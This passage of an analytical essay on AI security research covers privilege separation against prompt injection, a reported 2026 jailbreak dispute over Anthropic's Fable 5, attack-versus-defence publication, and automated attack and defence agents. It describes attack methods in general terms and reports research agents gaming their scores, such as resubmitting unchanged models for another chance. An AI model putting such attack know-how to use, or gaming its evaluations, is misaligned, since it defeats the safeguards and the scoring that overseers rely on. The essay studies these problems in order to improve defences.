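FAR.AI tested models only as chatbots, so its prices don't apply to prompt injection. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to prioritise developers' instructions over users'. Developers can also train a model to rank its user's request above anything it reads on a web page. But the model has to apply this ranking correctly every time, and academic defences that trained models to ignore injected instructions failed when researchers re-tested them.

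Privilege separation, which gives each part of an agent only the permissions it needs, instead limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice in an inbox and enter the amount in a spreadsheet:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a fixed list of steps.
2. A reading model sees the invoice but has no tools. It can only return the amount.
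3. Ordinary program code checks that the result is a number and puts it in the spreadsheet.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reading model may try to follow it but cannot send email. The planning model could have included that step, but it never receives the instruction.

A filter that misses 0.1% of injections will probably let at least one through in 1,000 attempts, but an agent that can't send email will send none even after a million, unless the code that enforces the restriction has a bug. Engineers have much more experience finding such bugs than predicting what a language model will do.

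To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get text in front of an agent, and the agent must have access to private data and a way to send it out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads the open web could run without access to the user's files, and one that handles private files could be limited to a few approved websites.

Privilege separation doesn't ensure that untrusted information is true. In the invoice example, an attacker could still change the amount, and the code would accept it because it is a number. Catching this would require a separate check, such as comparing the invoice with the original order.

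Having a planning model list an agent's steps before the agent reads untrusted text doesn't suit every task. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a manager's latest email asks, the planning model can't list the steps without knowing what the email says. The designer then has to let untrusted text influence the plan, refuse the task or ask the user to approve each action. Frequent approval requests tire people, who may start to accept them without reading. CaMeL, a design of this type, was also less useful with its checks on.

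### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over how much jailbreak resistance is enough. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use.

Both models were offline three days later. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also contacted officials. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the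 threat.

That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much it mattered. Sources told Axios that the researchers reached capabilities that threatened national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

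Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't fully independent, but her account supports the company's on the main technical point. The public case for a serious threat relies mostly on anonymous sources.

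The government also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that the shutdown wouldn't have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a company that relies on rapid repair has to take reports of new jailbreaks seriously. But 90 minutes isn't enough time to train and test a new classifier, and Anthropic says it had received no details of the government's concern.

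Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a later Axios article on two possible resolutions. Anthropic could make its models impossible to jailbreak, which might not be feasible, or change its attitude so that officials felt the company was listening. The eventual settlement was much closer to the second, but also included one specific repair.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

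Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so false alarms disrupt users less than outright refusals would.

This trade-off is harder in cybersecurity than for biological weapons, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may plan to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. The company calls this a safety margin and says that the jailbreaks reported up to then had only unlocked behaviour within the margin or other minor behaviour. The margin is useful, but the burden falls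 mostly on people who do legitimate security work.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
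- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a forum would score high on most of the criteria. The scale could give companies and officials a shared basis for deciding when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, but they would still have to agree on the scores, and the developer has an interest in low ones. Independent tests before release would help. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't show how secure Fable 5 was in June, because FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

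## Whether the imbalance is a problem and what would correct it

Attack papers could outnumber defence papers without anything being wrong, because nobody knows the right ratio. The case for concern depends on four premises: defences are what make systems secure, they get too little research, the way researchers earn credit contributes to this shortage, and changing how they earn it would improve protection. Zhang defends all four in some form. *Safety at Scale* calls the imbalance concerning because attacks are improving faster than safeguards. Each premise faces at least one serious objection, and the fourth faces the most.

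### Attack research as a test of defences

Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, so the first premise is true in a narrow sense. But a developer can't know whether a defence works until someone attacks it, so an attack paper may do as much for security as the defence it tests. Zhang accepts this and doesn't want fewer attack papers. *Safety at Scale* calls for ones that explain why an attack works, what previously unknown weakness it reveals, and whether other types of model share that weakness.

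Testing alone doesn't require so many attack papers, though. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published re-tests tend to break eight to thirteen at once. If three independent teams tested every new defence, and each of their papers covered ten defences, the field would need only 0.3 attack papers per defence paper for testing. The value of the remaining attack papers depends on the new weaknesses they reveal, and minor variants of known jailbreaks rarely reveal any. Testing in batches also means that a defence too obscure to be included may never get an independent test.

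### How much defence research is enough

Attacks and defences don't need to be equal in number, and Zhang doesn't claim they do. An attack-to-defence ratio of 1.24 can't show by itself that researchers neglect defence, because one defence can stop many attacks and one weakness may need a separate defence in every product that has it. Specific gaps are better evidence, such as the 17 membership inference attacks on diffusion models for which *Safety at Scale* lists no defence.

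A stronger objection is that attacks have to come first in a young field, because defenders who don't yet know how a system fails may protect the wrong part of it. Attack research can also save defenders work. For example, Zhang mentions a survey on reconstructing private data from shared training updates, which found some of the threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

Zhang has two replies. First, researchers have already studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction for years, so another attack there is probably worth less than a better defence. This is convincing for those subjects. Second, the gap between attack and defence papers should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened during the main years of growth. This argument is much weaker because Zhang measures the gap as a difference between two counts. If a field grows from 30 attack papers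 and 24 defence papers a year to 150 and 120, the difference rises from 6 to 30 while the ratio stays at 1.25.

New kinds of system also keep creating young areas within the field. The objection still holds for robots' long-term memory, which few attack or defence papers cover, but not for jailbreaks, where researchers have known for years that the main techniques work.

### Whether rewards would change anything

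The third premise is plausible but unproven, since no study has separated the effect of rewards from the difficulty of defence. For policy, it matters more whether researchers do more defence work when it becomes easier to publish. Concept erasure suggests that they do, because a free model and shared test prompts attracted a lot of defence work. However, much of that work only hides the concept, which leads to the main objection to the fourth premise.

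Weak defence papers can do harm because people may rely on the defences they propose. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A journal or funder that simply rewarded defence papers would probably get more like these. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on language models may bring no meaningful progress because the problems are so poorly defined. They find that newer models resist typical attacks better but have barely improved against the strongest ones. Extra defence papers could easily improve resistance to typical attacks and be mistaken for progress against the strongest.

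Zhang raises the worry about premature defences but responds only by asking for more realistic evaluation, which is the right request. The worry rules out raising the number of defence papers for its own sake, but it also supports spending more on testing defences, which is itself defence work.

Another objection is that there are enough defence papers but too little working protection. Many defences are too slow or expensive for a real product, or would require new hardware. Even running the published code can be difficult. *AutoAdvExBench* started from 211 varied defence papers with public code. Its team spent a few hours on each and got 46 of them (22%) working. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Those defences may be sound, but a company engineer who wants to try one would face the same obstacles.

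Zhang replies that public defence research still matters because private engineering doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works. This is true, but it concedes most of the point. By the end of the paper, Zhang asks for "defensive capacity", which includes deployment and maintenance as well as research. *Safety at Scale* also says that practical defences should work on many kinds of model, run efficiently, adapt to new attacks, and not require access to a model's parameters. Few papers could meet all these conditions, and much of the work, such as making a known filter ten times cheaper to run, would look incremental to a reviewer.

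These objections leave a narrower reason for concern. Large models lack defences that outsiders have tested hard and that engineers can use, and a higher share of defence papers wouldn't necessarily produce them.

### When publishing an attack helps defenders

An attack paper can help attackers as well as defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions that decide which side gains more. It was written after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from software security, where researchers usually report a flaw to the program's maker before publishing it.

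In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication gives attackers little if they would have found the same thing anyway or can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the finding is new to them and prompts more people to look for a solution, provided an effective solution exists and reaches everyone at a reasonable cost.

Ordinary software flaws often meet these conditions, because a patch may take only weeks to write and many programs update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with a flaw in door locks, described in a 2003 paper, that made it possible to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

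They tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. But they mostly have in mind people who use AI against society, for example by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "flaw" in that case is that people trust familiar voices, which nobody can patch. A flaw in a model is closer to a software flaw, so the conditions need a fresh look:

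| Flaw | Would attackers find it anyway? | Is there a lasting fix? | Can the fix reach every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak of a hosted model | Often | For that technique, but variants may still work | Yes |
| Prompt injection against agents | Often | Restricting the agent, which makes it less useful | Only if each developer changes its own agent |
| New automated attack algorithm | Less often | Sometimes | For hosted models only |
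| Way to strip safeguards from an open-weight model | Often | In later models at best | No |

These answers are rough judgements, but they show that the software analogy works best for hosted models. For example, when Anthropic trained a classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon had reported, every user got the new version at once. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak should warn the company first and publish after the fix. Even then, the paper may help attackers find a variant that the classifier misses.

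Publishing a weakness in an open-weight model can't protect the copies that people have already downloaded. It can persuade developers to protect the next model differently, for instance by filtering its training data, but a general description of the weakness would do this nearly as well as ready-to-run code.

Researchers who publish attacks often justify it by saying that the flaws already exist. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in current defences for agents, says this and adds that disclosure lets others build better protection. *Claudini* similarly argues that silence helps only the attackers who would find the flaws anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework exposes a gap in this reasoning, since a flaw can exist for years before attackers learn of it, and less capable attackers matter too. *Claudini* makes a better argument when it says that its attacks are of limited use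 against closed systems because they need access to a model's parameters.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, code for another variant of a known jailbreak is hard to justify, because defenders learn little from it and it is most useful to the least skilled attackers.

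Private warnings work only if they reach the right people. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents in AI. Only three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Many of the researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. This matters most when a flaw affects many companies' models, because whoever finds it has to notify each company separately.

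After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a shared form that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. The form should remove a lot of duplicated effort, but it is too early to know whether it will also lead to faster repairs.

### Automated attacks

AI agents now do some of the research on attacks and defences, and their first successes were in attack. People in this debate often assume that skilled humans do the research.

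*AutoAdvExBench* tested agents on 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to write a program that altered the images within a set limit. The attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). On 24 simpler versions written for a self-study course, an agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 (75%).

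The difference came largely from messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of one software library. The agents used models from early 2025, so the results are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. Attacking each defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees.

A year later, the agents in *Claudini* were improving on existing attacks. They could read the code of 33 existing methods, write a new one, test it and try again. Their best attack on an OpenAI model that screens text for policy violations succeeded in 80% of test cases, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another attack, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against the largest version of the injection-resistant model MetaSecAlign. The best existing method succeeded 82% of the time.

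Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas. When the main agent started with only one existing method instead of all 33, its best attack was far worse, even though it could search the internet. This somewhat changes the question of whether to publish attack code, because if an agent can turn a library of it into something stronger, more people are skilled enough to benefit from each release.

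Attack tools can also help defenders, who can run them before releasing a system. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for both attacks on a coding agent and the reason each one worked, which gives developers a better idea of what to repair.

### Automated defences

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). Two of these, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve an attacker. The others include deception, flattery and claims that a source doesn't support.

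For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could see the other agents' results but none of the test questions. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score used the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

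$$\frac{\text{new result} - \text{original result}}{\text{perfect result} - \text{original result}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that helped on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

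The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, to conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

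In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72%.

For jailbreaks and prompt injection, these results have the same weakness as many human-written defence papers. The agents trained against benchmarks, and the jailbreak set contained only three types of attack. A held-out benchmark is a fairer test than a familiar one, but it doesn't show whether a defence would withstand an attacker who studies the finished model. The obvious next experiment is to have agents attack the defences that other agents have produced.

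Automated defence also needs closer supervision than automated attack, because people soon notice when an attack doesn't work, but a defence that doesn't work can appear to work until a real attacker arrives. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. The agents in *Claudini* also began to game their score in one run, but the trick failed on new test cases.

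*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger for alignment research in general. Even if the agents are honest, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers may then trust an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing behaviours that existing tests can measure, but this approach can't help with failures that nobody has written a test for.

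### What each remedy would change

Zhang admits not naming any specific measures. *Safety at Scale* names several but gives no evidence that they work. Some likely remedies have a partial track record elsewhere.

**Requiring adaptive tests** would screen out defences that fail at the first serious attempt to break them. The tests wouldn't be enough on their own, because defences for image classifiers kept failing after their developers had run such tests. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive attacks written by AI agents, which would leave less to the developer's discretion. This rule would suit some defences better than others, because the agents in that study worked on only one family of text attacks.

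Such a rule would probably reduce the number of defence papers, so the attack-to-defence ratio could worsen even as the research improved. Conferences could balance this rule with a stricter one for attack papers. In *Claudini*, ordinary automatic tuning cut the strongest existing method's error on new test cases from 4.02 to 2.45. A new attack may therefore look better only because the attacks it was compared with ran on default settings.

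**Paid challenges** bring in skilled people who have no stake in the defence. They have the best record of any remedy discussed here, since paid testers found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's early classifiers and fewer in the redesigned ones. They can also be cheap. The agent-hijacking contest's $20,000 in prizes would pay for only about 133 hours of expert time at the rate Chen and colleagues paid. Their main drawback is that the best attackers may not enter.

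Shared test platforms would make defences easier to develop and compare. *Safety at Scale* suggests that companies offer a separate interface for safety research, so that outsiders can test models without affecting ordinary users. If the interface also kept old model versions available, researchers could repeat one another's experiments. Developers may design their defences to pass a fixed set of tests, so *Safety at Scale* proposes publishing procedures that generate new test cases.

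Protected access would let researchers test commercial models without fear of a ban or a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that companies' terms of service deterred some good-faith testing, and that the companies' own researcher access programmes were too small and not independent enough. It proposed that developers promise good-faith researchers legal protection and stop suspending their accounts. These changes would mostly produce more attack papers, because researchers could send harmful prompts but still couldn't change a system's defences.

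**Publishing industrial defences** would give outsiders realistic systems to improve, but attackers could learn from them too. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a detector for machine-written news whose developers used it to discard the articles it caught, leaving articles that were harder to detect. But as Rando and colleagues point out, outsiders can't properly check how secure a closed system is. A company can reduce this conflict by publishing a system's design, costs and failure rates while keeping the trained filter private. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers come fairly close to this, since other researchers can learn from them but can't practise attacks on a copy of the classifiers.

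Dedicated funding is the remedy with the least evidence, but it could pay for work that earns researchers little publication credit, such as keeping old defence code running, re-testing one defence at a time, and training models from scratch on filtered data. A funder could test whether it helps by choosing at random among equally good proposals. A few years later, the funder would pay an independent team to attack what both the funded and unfunded groups had built.
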